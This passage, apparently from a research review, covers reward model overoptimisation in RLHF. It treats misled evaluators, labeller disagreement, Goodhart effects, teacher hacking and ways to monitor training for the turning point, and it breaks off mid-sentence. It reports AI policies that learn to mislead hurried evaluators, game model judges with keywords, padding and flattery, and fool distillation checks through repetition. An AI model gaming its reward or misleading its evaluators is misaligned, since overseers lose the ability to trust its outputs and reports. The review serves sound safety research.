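The training results may not apply to normal practice, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, traced much of the effect to bugs. The training code cut the reading passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. Since the policy could not learn to answer correctly, it is unsurprising that it learned to persuade instead. When they fixed the bugs and repeated the experiment based on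 Chatbot Arena votes with a newer model, the policy became much more accurate instead of more misleading. They did not repeat the other two experiments, and they still accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

The bugs affected how the policies learned, but the evaluators did accept the wrong answers. So I would treat the study as good evidence that people in a hurry can be fooled, but weak evidence that ordinary training teaches models to fool them. The correct answers to the reading questions came from people who had no time limit, so the evaluators might have caught many of the errors if they had had more time.

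### Disagreement that isn't error

People can also disagree without anyone being mistaken, so dropping the pairs they disagree about would remove real differences in taste or values along with the noise.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tried to find out where disagreement comes from by having people label the same data in two ways. They took 720 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF and recruited 33 people through a graduate computer science course. The participants rated each answer from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose the better answer in each pair or said that neither was better. Two people labelled each pair, and the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

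People's choices matched the preferences implied by their own ratings on 60% of pairs. Many of the mismatches involved a tie in either the ratings or the choice, but on 12% of pairs people chose one answer and rated the other higher. Two people choosing between the same answers agreed on 59% of pairs.

The sets of pairs that people strongly disagreed about in the two formats had an overlap of only 0.25, where 1 would be a complete match and chance would give roughly 0.1 to 0.15. If people disagreed because some pairs were hard to judge or because they had settled differences in taste, they should have disagreed about the same pairs in both formats. The low overlap suggests that much of the disagreement came from the format or from passing impressions, and less from stable differences in taste.

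Some disagreement must still be about values, as with the religious and secular answers to someone struggling with a loss. To identify it, researchers need each person to vote on the same two answers more than once. If one person chooses A twice and another chooses B twice, they may well have different tastes. But two people choosing at random would also produce this pattern one time in eight, so a single pair of voters is weak evidence.

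Even when labellers disagree consistently, they may be interpreting the question differently rather than disagreeing about the answer. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one labeller may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Clearer instructions might remove this kind of disagreement, but not a difference in values.

### Votes, considered preferences and norms

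How developers should treat a doubtful vote depends on why votes matter. One view is that a vote has authority because a person cast it, so a developer who lets a teacher overrule it replaces that person's choice with someone else's. This is most convincing when people judge answers to their own questions, as in Chatbot Arena. It is less convincing for crowdworkers, who judge answers to strangers' questions under a developer's instructions. Even people judging answers to their own questions have not chosen to be misinformed when they vote for an answer with an invented statistic.

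A defender of votes could reply that elections count uninformed votes too, because letting officials discard them would be worse. That is a good reason to distrust developers who quietly discard labels, but it doesn't count against giving labelers better information and asking them again.

Those who appeal to considered preferences don't have to treat an oversight as a choice, but somebody has to decide what a person would prefer on reflection, and developers could easily attribute their own opinions to everyone else. Developers can avoid most of this danger by letting people reflect and then choose for themselves. They still decide what evidence to show, though, and some people may have no settled preference, so reflection may create a preference instead of revealing one. Different but equally fair ways of reflecting could then lead the same person to different answers, and developers would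 do better to treat that pair of responses as undecided.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong target altogether. They think an assistant should meet standards that suit its role and that the people affected could accept. Votes are useful as data about those standards, since a crowdworker who picks the less harmful answer is applying a standard of harmlessness and may not personally want that answer. In the wifi example, the crowdworker's vote is one piece of evidence about how a good assistant would respond.

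But people often accept a norm without having thought about it. Most would agree that an assistant should respect autonomy, but Ghafouri and colleagues warn that such agreement may itself be a non-attitude, or may depend on how the principle is worded. A fallible labeller or the teacher also still has to apply the norm to particular answers. Supporters of norms can reply that people can read, dispute and revise a written standard, which they can't do with thousands of votes absorbed into a reward model. They can also test whether people stand by a norm after seeing what it requires in real cases. Any standard would need regular revision, because training captures it at one moment while people and the world continue to change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes this point about preference data.

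The best standard probably depends on the subject. None of these views gives a good reason to reward an invented fact. On matters of tone or faith, the user's choice should count most, because the user bears the consequences. When an answer could endanger other people, norms that those people could accept should count for more than the user's choice.

### Asking people again

A teacher that disagrees with crowd votes may be wrong about what people want, or it may have picked the answers those people would prefer if they knew more. To find out which, researchers can show people the disputed pairs again, this time with evidence, more time or an expert's help, and see whether their votes shift toward the teacher's choices.

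Some votes will move towards the teacher even if nobody is persuaded. Suppose a person would choose answer A 70% of the time, and the teacher always chooses A. The pair is disputed only if the person happened to choose B. If researchers simply ask again, there is a 70% chance that the person will choose A and seem to have been persuaded. This resembles the selection effect that He and colleagues found when they looked only at items on which raters disagreed.

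The test therefore needs a control group. Researchers could return a random half of the disputed pairs with the evidence and the other half without it. If 55% of votes move to the teacher's choice with the evidence and 30% move without it, the evidence accounts for 25 percentage points of the shift.

Researchers also have to recheck some pairs on which people and the teacher agreed. Suppose they agreed on 70 pairs out of 100, and after seeing evidence, people side with the teacher on 18 of the other 30. Agreement appears to rise to 88%, but if people would also reject the teacher's choice on 10 of the original 70 after seeing evidence, it is only 78%. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), people rechecked cases where two model judges disagreed with a benchmark's labels, along with 20 cases where both judges had matched the label.

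People who recheck disputed labels shouldn't rely on evidence from the teacher. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), people reassessed disputed labels for factual errors while looking at two models' reasons, which could easily have swayed them. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 were better than paid people at steering participants towards wrong answers. *JEV-as-a-Judge* more safely allowed reference material, calculators and code, but no AI assistants. Researchers should also hide the teacher's choice from the people checking the labels.

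Several studies have carried out parts of this test. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), a human assessor and GPT-4o judged whether cited passages supported the sentences that cited them. A new human judge then reassessed 537 of the cases where they disagreed. In assessments made from scratch, the new judge agreed more with GPT-4o (a kappa of nearly 0.3) than with the original assessor (about zero). But the original assessor never reconsidered these cases, so the result could reflect a difference between two people. Whether a passage supports a sentence is also a more factual question than which of two answers is better.

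Hosking and colleagues found that people who had just checked an answer for errors gave overall scores that reflected those errors more closely. They describe this as priming, because the checklist influenced what people cared about. Alternatively, people may have cared about errors all along but not been looking for them. A re-judgment test has the same ambiguity, so its evidence should cover an answer's strengths as well as its faults.

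The most useful evidence about advice may be what happens after someone follows it. *RLHS* (2025) proposes showing evaluators a simulated outcome of following a chatbot's advice before they rate it. A shopper who liked a confident recommendation might rate it lower after learning that the product lacks a feature they needed. This could also help with flattery, which users tend to rate highly at the time. But the simulation has to be realistic, or evaluators will judge the advice by consequences that wouldn't have occurred.

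If people who see the evidence move towards the teacher's choice clearly more than the control group does, the original votes probably missed something. If people stand by their votes, the teacher is probably wrong about what they want. If a pair still divides people after they have seen the evidence and voted several times, the difference is likely one of taste or values, and no single label is right for everyone. If people keep changing their votes with or without evidence, they may have no preference for the policy to learn.

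No published study appears to have run the full test on a teacher's preference labels. Expert help and extra time are expensive, but researchers need them only for a sample of pairs. Repeating items is much cheaper. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 labelling project would add $250. This would be enough to show which labellers are unreliable, but not what they would prefer if they knew more.

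## Why does more optimisation widen the gap?

Asking people again can settle whether the teacher was right about a particular pair of answers, but it doesn't stop the errors in the policy's scores from growing as developers optimise the policy harder.

It helps to split the error in two. For any answer, let H be its value to people, T the teacher's score, and R the score from a reward model fitted to the teacher's labels, all on the same scale. Then

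R − H = (R − T) + (T − H)

Suppose an answer deserves 4 out of 10, but the teacher would give it 6 and the reward model gives it 9. Of the reward model's five-point overestimate, three points come from copying the teacher imperfectly and two from the teacher's own error.

More teacher labels shrink the first part, because the reward model gets better at predicting the teacher. Having the teacher score answers directly during training, as Lee and colleagues did, nearly removes it, leaving only the teacher's inconsistency. Neither step changes T − H. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) make the same point in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They write that when a model supplies the labels, training targets a simplified version of that model's approximation of human values, rather than a simplified version of the values themselves.

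### How selection finds errors

A reward model can be right on average and still overrate the answers that training favours. Suppose that H and the total error, R − H, are independent and normally distributed across answers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that the error averages zero. If someone draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest R (best-of-n sampling), then on average half of the winner's score comes from H and half from error.

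| Answers drawn (n) | Average score of the winner (R) | Its average value (H) | Its average error (R − H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The reward model is the same in every row. The gap widens because a high score partly reflects quality and partly reflects scoring errors in the response's favour, so choosing the highest-scoring response selects for both. Reinforcement learning does the same more gradually.

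The gap can still widen when a model scores outputs directly, because T − H remains. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an optimiser revised an agent to raise a model judge's score. The agent ended up echoing keywords the judge responded to, which was an easier way to score well than being more precise. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes a similar outcome for models trained against judges that had no reference answer to check. The errors carried over to judges from other model families, so adding a second judge might not have caught them.

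In the table, though, H keeps rising. A widening gap means the score increasingly exaggerates the improvement, but the answers aren't necessarily getting worse.

### The gold-model experiment

Finding out whether they do get worse requires measuring quality at many points in training, which would take a huge number of human labels. The founding experiment on overoptimisation, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), used a model in place of people. This "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised policies against those models, and then scored the policies' answers with the gold model.

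The smaller reward models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Simple formulas fitted the gold scores well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, and set the starting policy's gold score to zero. Then

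- for best-of-n sampling, gold score = d(a − b·d)
- for reinforcement learning, gold score = d(a − b·log d)

Here a reflects how fast quality improves at first, and b how fast the improvement wears off. Both depend on the method, the reward model and the amount of data. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement.

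For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). In an invented example with a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
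| 1,024 | 5.93 | 2.44 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 1,024 answers is therefore only slightly worse than choosing from 147. Distance grows with the logarithm of n, so the gold score would not fall back to zero until n reached about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the real formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

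In reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), so with a = 1, halving b from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the peak from a distance of 2.7 to 20. Larger reward models had a smaller b and about the same a, so policies could train further against them before quality fell. More labels also helped, although reward models fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. Quadrupling the number of labels improved a reward model substantially, but training for four passes over the same labels made no difference.

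More surprisingly, a larger policy's gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one's, although the larger policy started out better and gained less. Also surprisingly, a KL penalty did not improve the gold score that a policy reached at a given KL divergence. It only kept the policy closer to its starting point, much as stopping early would, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their training settings. KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement.

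### Why quality falls, and when it doesn't

Gao and colleagues think the main cause of the downturn is unfamiliar answers. Suppose that answers in the training data run from 50 to 300 words and the longer ones are usually better. A reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. The policy then writes 1,000-word answers, which are unlike any in the reward model's training comparisons, and the extra length no longer helps. The error is now largest for the answers that training favours. Independent noise like that in the first table can't explain the downturn, because it makes the true value rise more slowly than the score but never fall.

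Fresh labels can correct this. If developers divide a distance d into k equal rounds and fit a new reward model before each, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts a gold score b·d·log k higher than with a single round. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 2.7, the score is 1.36 with one round and 3.24 with four. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues expect it to break down if the rounds become too short. If a teacher supplies the fresh labels, they correct only R − T.

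### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the reward as true value plus error. They show that a KL penalty can fail completely if extreme errors are common enough to make the error distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

A hypothetical example shows why the tail of the reward distribution matters. Suppose a policy gives answers that score above t a fraction 10/t of the time, and otherwise behaves like the starting model. This raises its average reward by about 10 points. Its KL divergence from the starting model depends on how rarely that model gave such answers.

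| Score to exceed (t) | How often the policy exceeds it | Cost if the starting chance is 1/t³ (heavy tail) | Cost if the starting chance is e^(−t) (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With a heavy tail, the policy can get the same reward with almost no KL divergence by giving ever rarer and more extreme answers, whereas a light tail still requires about 10 nats.

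Kwa and colleagues prove that when a reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model and has a finite average, some policies combine an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. They assume that the reward depends only on the finished text, as it usually does for language models. If true value is light-tailed, so that the extreme rewards come from errors, these policies are no better than the starting model. The proof doesn't require error to be independent of value. It shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them.

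A second theorem gives conditions under which there is no downturn. The best policy's true value grows without limit as developers weaken the KL penalty towards zero, provided that value and error are independent and both light-tailed, value has no upper limit, and the reward varies continuously.

The same contrast appears without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues also consider discarding every answer whose reward falls below a threshold, again assuming that value and error are independent and that the average value is finite. If the error's tail is slightly heavier than the definition of heavy-tailed requires and value's tail is much thinner, the surviving answers end up no better than average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and value has no upper limit, the surviving answers keep getting better.

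More optimisation can stop improving answers if the reward model's errors are not independent of answer quality. Suppose a reward model makes no errors on very good or very bad answers, but makes large errors in both directions on middling ones. Its scores are right on average at every level of quality. Yet the highest scores go almost entirely to middling answers, because only those can be overrated, and the value of the selected answers stops rising.

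Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the rewards from two public reward models, including Starling, which was trained on GPT-4's labels. They mostly found light tails. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score extremely highly. Producing the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03 points. These results are reassuring about the reward, but they are only indirect evidence about its error, and the search could not cover every possible text. Light-tailed errors that are independent of the answers' quality should not cause a downturn, so Kwa and colleagues suggest that the downturn Gao and colleagues observed came from errors that depended on quality.

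A teacher that scores answers from 1 to 10 can't produce extreme rewards, which rules out this failure, but it can still give a bad answer a 10.

### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and related methods show the same pattern, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, each with seven settings for how far the policy could move. GPT-4 then compared the policies' summaries with those in the dataset.

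Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When the researchers allowed the policy to move far, its win rate often peaked after only a quarter of a pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the results don't establish the exact shape. Correcting for length didn't remove the downturn.

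The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, deteriorated almost immediately. The largest, with 6.9 billion, showed little or no downturn when trained with IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the two answers instead of an ever larger one.

More optimisation widens the gap partly because preference labels give no information about most possible answers. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one label preferring A to B and one preferring B to A. The DPO loss depends only on how A's probability compares with B's. The loss is therefore as low for a policy that splits its answers evenly between A and B as for one that almost always gives C, which no labeller has seen.

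Rafailov and colleagues generalise this under two conditions. It must be possible to change the probabilities of the labelled answers without affecting any recorded comparison, and every prompt must have at least one answer missing from the data. Infinitely many policies then minimise the loss while giving some probability to unlabelled answers. The second condition almost always holds, and conflicting labels can satisfy the first. The result doesn't establish which of these policies training will reach, but in a small simulation all three methods moved substantial probability to answers outside the data.

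### Teacher hacking

Something similar can happen without preference labels, when a student model copies a teacher's token probabilities. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) defines teacher hacking as training in which the student gets closer to the teacher but further from what the teacher was supposed to represent.

To measure it, the researchers used three models. An "oracle" with 3 billion parameters stood in for the truth. A smaller teacher and a still smaller student first learned from 25,000 of the oracle's news summaries, and the student then learned from the teacher on 200,000 prompts. When the student made 50 passes over a fixed set of the teacher's summaries, it kept getting closer to the teacher, but its distance from the oracle fell and then rose. The researchers measured both distances on new prompts, so this was not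 ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well only on its training data.

The problem did not arise in the first one to three passes, and it disappeared when the teacher or the student wrote new summaries for every pass. Spreading the same number of summaries over fewer prompts made it worse. Fresh and varied data therefore helped the student learn the teacher's general behaviour rather than the quirks of one set of examples. But even a student that copied the teacher perfectly would be as far from the oracle as the teacher is.

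Fresh data may not always be enough. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) studied students that write their own answers while the teacher supplies token probabilities for those answers. A student could start repeating itself, and the teacher, given the repetitive text, would predict more repetition, so the two models appeared to agree. Sixteen repetitions cut the measured KL divergence by a factor of 63, although the student's reasoning had not improved.

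### How far the labels allow training to go

Gao and colleagues found that more labels helped but did not find a clear rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. For M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that

average gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of quality between answers and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms is smaller limits the gain. Beyond K = log(1 + 2pM), moving further from the starting model can't raise the ceiling, because the labels don't contain enough information to show which answers are better.

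If p is 0.01, then 100,000 comparisons support a distance of about 7.6 nats, and a million support 9.9. Ten times as much data therefore raises the maximum gain by only 14%.

The theorem assumes that the quality of each answer is an independent draw from the same normal distribution. It also assumes that developers choose the pairs to compare without knowing which answers are good or which prompts will come up, and that the starting policy doesn't favour better answers. The labels can be perfect or follow the Bradley–Terry model. A matching result shows that a policy can achieve a gain of the same general form, given enough data, suitable comparisons and a suitable starting policy. In that construction the gain levels off without falling, so the theorem indicates where further optimisation stops helping, but not how much harm it does.

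Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the best gold score that best-of-n sampling could reach with up to 8,192 answers. With the smallest reward model and noise-free labels, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and one based on log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence is much stronger for diminishing returns than for the exact formula. The researchers added new prompts as they added comparisons, so some of the benefit may have come from more varied prompts. They left tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

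### What a gold model can't show

In these gold-model experiments, the model that supplies the labels also defines what counts as good. T and H are therefore the same by construction, and the whole downturn comes from R − T. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this as their study's main limitation. Their set-up leaves out any overoptimisation caused by labels that differ from what people actually want.

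Suppose a reward model copies its teacher perfectly. The teacher gives an answer one more point for every hundred words of explanation, whereas people value the first few hundred words and then tire of reading more.

| Hundreds of words added | Teacher's score (T), which equals R | Value to people (H) | T − H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
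| 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

An experiment that used this teacher as the gold model would show steady improvement through the whole table, even though the value to people peaked at 400 words. AlpacaFarm had the same limitation when GPT-4 both supplied the training labels and judged the results. The downturns Rafailov and colleagues found have a related limitation, because GPT-4 judged the summaries and people's ratings might have peaked earlier or later.

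Tiapkin and colleagues' design comes closer, because their teacher differs from the oracle. But the teacher learned from that oracle, and both are language models. A real teacher may differ from people in ways this set-up can't reproduce, such as a preference for flattery or for text that it can easily predict.

Cheap teacher labels could even increase the danger. Under Aouad and colleagues' rule, having more labels justifies moving the policy further from its starting point, and this will look safe on the teacher's own scores. But the policy will then produce answers further from any that people have rated, and T − H may be much larger on those answers than on the pairs that developers originally checked.

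## How can the turning point be detected?

The teacher's scores can keep rising after people start to like the policy's answers less, so developers need held-out human evaluation to find the turning point. This means having people judge the policy's answers, keeping those judgments out of training, and repeating the evaluation as the policy changes.

### Monitoring a training run

A workable procedure has five steps.

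1. Save checkpoints, which are copies of the policy at different stages of training. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) selects a new checkpoint each time the reward has risen by at least 0.05 since the last one, and always includes the checkpoint with the highest reward. It makes sense to add a few at regular intervals of KL divergence, because a policy can keep changing after its reward levels off.
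2. Fix a set of prompts before training starts. They should resemble what users will ask, and none should appear in the training data. Using the same prompts throughout means that a change in the results can't come from easier questions.
3. At each checkpoint, have people compare the policy's answers with those of a fixed opponent, such as the starting model, without knowing which is which. If possible, mix answers from several checkpoints in each batch, so that a change of raters doesn't look like a change in the policy. Raters need enough time and evidence to avoid being misled.
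4. Plot the human win rate against both the proxy score and the KL divergence.
5. Stop or relabel when the human curve flattens or falls.

Suppose a run produces these results:

| Checkpoint | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy score | Human win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6.1 | 56% |
| B | 5 | 6.8 | 62% |
| C | 10 | 7.3 | 63% |
| D | 18 | 7.7 | 57% |

Stopping would mean releasing B or C. Relabelling would mean collecting new preference labels on C's answers and training from C, but who should provide the labels depends on what went wrong. If the proxy is a reward model, developers can have the teacher compare C's answers with D's. If the teacher prefers C's, the reward model is wrong and new teacher labels should help. If the teacher prefers D's, the new labels should come from people.

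### How many comparisons it takes

Human win rates are noisy. If each comparison is independent, the standard error of a win rate p from n comparisons is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

AlpacaFarm's evaluation has 805 instructions. With that many comparisons and a win rate near 50%, the standard error of the win rate is about 1.8 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 3.5 points either side.

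Comparing two checkpoints takes more data, because both win rates are uncertain. To tell 55% from 50%, each checkpoint needs about

2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,570 comparisons

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (80% power). With 805 comparisons per checkpoint, developers would miss a five-point fall about half the time. Detecting a two-point fall would take about 9,800 comparisons per checkpoint. At the $1.30 per human comparison that Banerjee and colleagues assumed, 1,570 comparisons cost about $2,000, so monitoring ten checkpoints would cost about $20,000.

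Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends comparing two systems item by item, which reduces the uncertainty when both tend to do well or badly on the same items. If the two systems' results on the same prompts have a correlation of 0.5, the number of comparisons needed falls by half, to about 785 for each checkpoint.

Raters can also compare the two checkpoints with each other. Under Bradley–Terry, a policy that wins 55% against some opponent would also win 55% against a policy that ties with that opponent. Detecting this difference directly takes about 785 comparisons in total, a quarter of the 3,140 needed to test both policies separately against the shared opponent. The shared opponent is still useful for drawing a curve over many checkpoints, so developers might use it for routine checks and keep direct comparisons for suspected falls.

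Asking more people about the same few prompts is less useful than asking about new prompts. If 1,570 votes came from ten people on each of 157 prompts, and votes on the same prompt had a correlation of 0.2, they would carry about as much information as 560 independent votes.

Measuring many checkpoints can also produce a false peak. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, each with a true win rate of 55%. With 805 comparisons each, the highest measured win rate would average 57.7% by luck alone, and the next checkpoint would then look like a decline. Developers should compare the apparent peak with a later checkpoint on new prompts before acting on it.

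### A case with known answers

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, used yes-or-no legal questions, which have an answer key, unlike most open-ended tasks. They trained Qwen3-8B with a formula that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length but not correctness, which they recorded separately throughout training. At three checkpoints early in the 476-step run, they tested the model on 84 held-out questions.

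| Training step | KL divergence | Proxy reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 0.500 |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 0.440 |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 0.333 |

The proxy reward rose while the number of correct answers fell from 42 to 37 to 28. If the checkpoints are treated as independent samples, the whole fall from 42 to 28 is statistically significant but neither smaller drop is, so a developer who compared each checkpoint only with the one before could have missed the decline. Monitoring the KL divergence might not have revealed it either. Training software often reports the divergence per token, and a limit copied from a project that measured it over whole answers would then be far too high.

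By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen from 50.0% to 7.2%, mostly because the policy now rarely gave an answer. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer line fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. The formula rewarded more words than fitted within the 256-token limit, and the prompt required the answer to come last, so the limit may have cut it off. Of the 35 or so responses with an answer, 65.7% were correct, compared with 55.6% before training, but these are too few responses to show an improvement.

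The accuracy curve showed that something had gone wrong, but someone had to read the responses to find out what. The study used only one model, one training run and a reward far cruder than a teacher's judgment, so the decline might be later or gentler with a real teacher.

### Cheaper warning signs

Developers can run cheaper checks more often and use them to decide when to pay for human evaluation.

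**Disagreement among reward models.** Developers can train several reward models on the same labels, each with a different random seed. The models' scores tend to diverge more on answers unlike the labeled ones, so growing disagreement suggests that the policy has moved beyond what the labels cover.

An ensemble (a group of models used together) can't reveal errors that all its members share. If the members' errors are equally large and any two have a correlation of ρ, averaging k members leaves this fraction of the error variance:

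ρ + (1 − ρ) / k

With ρ at 0.5, four members leave 62.5% of the variance, and any number of members would leave at least 50%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training on the average of suitable unbiased reward models approaches the best achievable result, and that the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. It also explains why shared mistakes survive averaging. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) had already found that ensembles trained on human preference data reduced reward hacking, but that several kinds of it persisted. Reward models that learned from the same teacher will tend to share its errors, so they may agree closely about an answer that people dislike.

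**A judge from an unrelated family.** *Rubric Dropout* (2026) graded the policy every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family. It also tracked the share of rubric criteria that the training judge marked as met and the stronger judge rejected. The paper argues that a fixed bias in either judge would move that judge's whole score curve up or down, but could not make one curve fall while the other rose.

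That is true of a bias that adds the same amount to every answer, but many biases depend on the answer. If the second judge takes off half a point for every hundred extra words, and the policy's answers grow by 400 words, its score falls by two points even if people like the longer answers just as much. The opposite bias is more dangerous, because if both judges reward padding, both curves can rise while people's ratings fall.

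*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, taking their unanimous verdict on each criterion. When compared with human graders in medicine and science, the individual models scored 79.4 to 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure that gives passes and fails equal weight. They agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with one another, but the researchers treat the panel as a stronger reference rather than as the truth. The panel also used the same rubrics as the training judge, so it will miss anything people care about that the rubrics leave out.

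Developers can look for the turning point by having people rate some of the policy's answers and checking whether the correlation between proxy scores and human ratings is falling. Sahoo and Shenk calculated a similar rolling correlation between their formula's scores and correctness, which stayed near zero and ended at −0.02. This showed that the formula was a poor guide, but it did not identify a turning point.

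A correlation can also make the proxy look worse or better than it is. If training makes all the answers similarly good, the correlation may fall because there is less variation to predict, even though the proxy is no worse. If the proxy overrates every answer from a late checkpoint by two points, the correlation within that checkpoint doesn't change. Developers therefore also need to compare average scores between checkpoints.

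Drift in style is easy to track by measuring response length, word frequencies and how often the policy agrees with users at every checkpoint. A change in any of these is a reason to investigate, but it may be an improvement, such as more agreement with users who are right. This method also misses changes in anything nobody thought to measure.

Sahoo and Shenk built a warning score that failed for a different reason. It used the same three features as the reward, whereas a warning sign should measure something the reward doesn't. The score depended almost entirely on length, so once nearly all the responses had reached the length limit, nearly all of them got the maximum score, and it could no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

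Some researchers have combined such signals into automatic stopping rules. *EvalStop* (2026) stops runs based on their scores in separate evaluations. In simulation, 98% of the runs it stopped were overoptimised, and it wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. The 98% figure depends on how common overoptimised runs are. If only one run in 20 were overoptimised, a rule with the same false alarm rate would have a figure of 78%, even if it caught every bad run.

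Stopping early with a reward hacking detector also beat a KL penalty in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), but GPT-4 judged the results, so people might have chosen a different stopping point. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces another way to test detectors, a testbed that gives the training judge a known bias so that researchers know what a detector should find. A detector that passes this test could still miss biases that researchers didn't think to include.

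### Correcting a model judge with human votes

Prediction-powered inference combines many cheap model judgments with a few human ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites a 2023 paper in *Science* by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues for the method. A model judges every comparison, people judge a random sample of them, and the sample shows how far off the model is:

estimated human win rate = model's win rate on all comparisons + average of (human verdict − model verdict) on the sample

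Suppose the judge gives the policy a 62% win rate over 10,000 comparisons. On a random 500 of these, the judge gives the policy 61% and people give it 54%. The judge's rate is 7 points higher than people's on this sample, so subtracting 7 points from 62% gives a corrected estimate of 55%.

Without a correction for the judge's errors, the result can be wrong and look too certain. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that the usual confidence intervals for win rates measured by an LLM judge were too narrow because they ignore those errors.

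How much human work this saves depends on how well the judge predicts individual votes. For win rates near 50%, the simple formula above is more precise than the human votes alone only if the judge agrees with people on more than 75% of comparisons. Below that, the correction adds more noise than the judge removes. Many preference judges fall short of 75%. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched human preferences on 68.34% of comparisons.

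A later version, PPI++, solves this by giving the judge less weight when it predicts votes poorly. With unlimited model judgments and win rates near 50%, the share of human votes still needed is about

1 − (2 × agreement rate − 1)²

A judge that agrees with people 68.34% of the time reduces the 1,570 votes for each checkpoint only to about 1,360, or 87%. At 90% agreement, they would fall to about 565. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* tries to make a mediocre judge more useful by training a classifier to predict where the judge will agree with people, then using those predictions to filter its labels.

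It would be tempting to measure the judge's error once, early in training, and apply the same correction to every later checkpoint. An invented example shows the danger:

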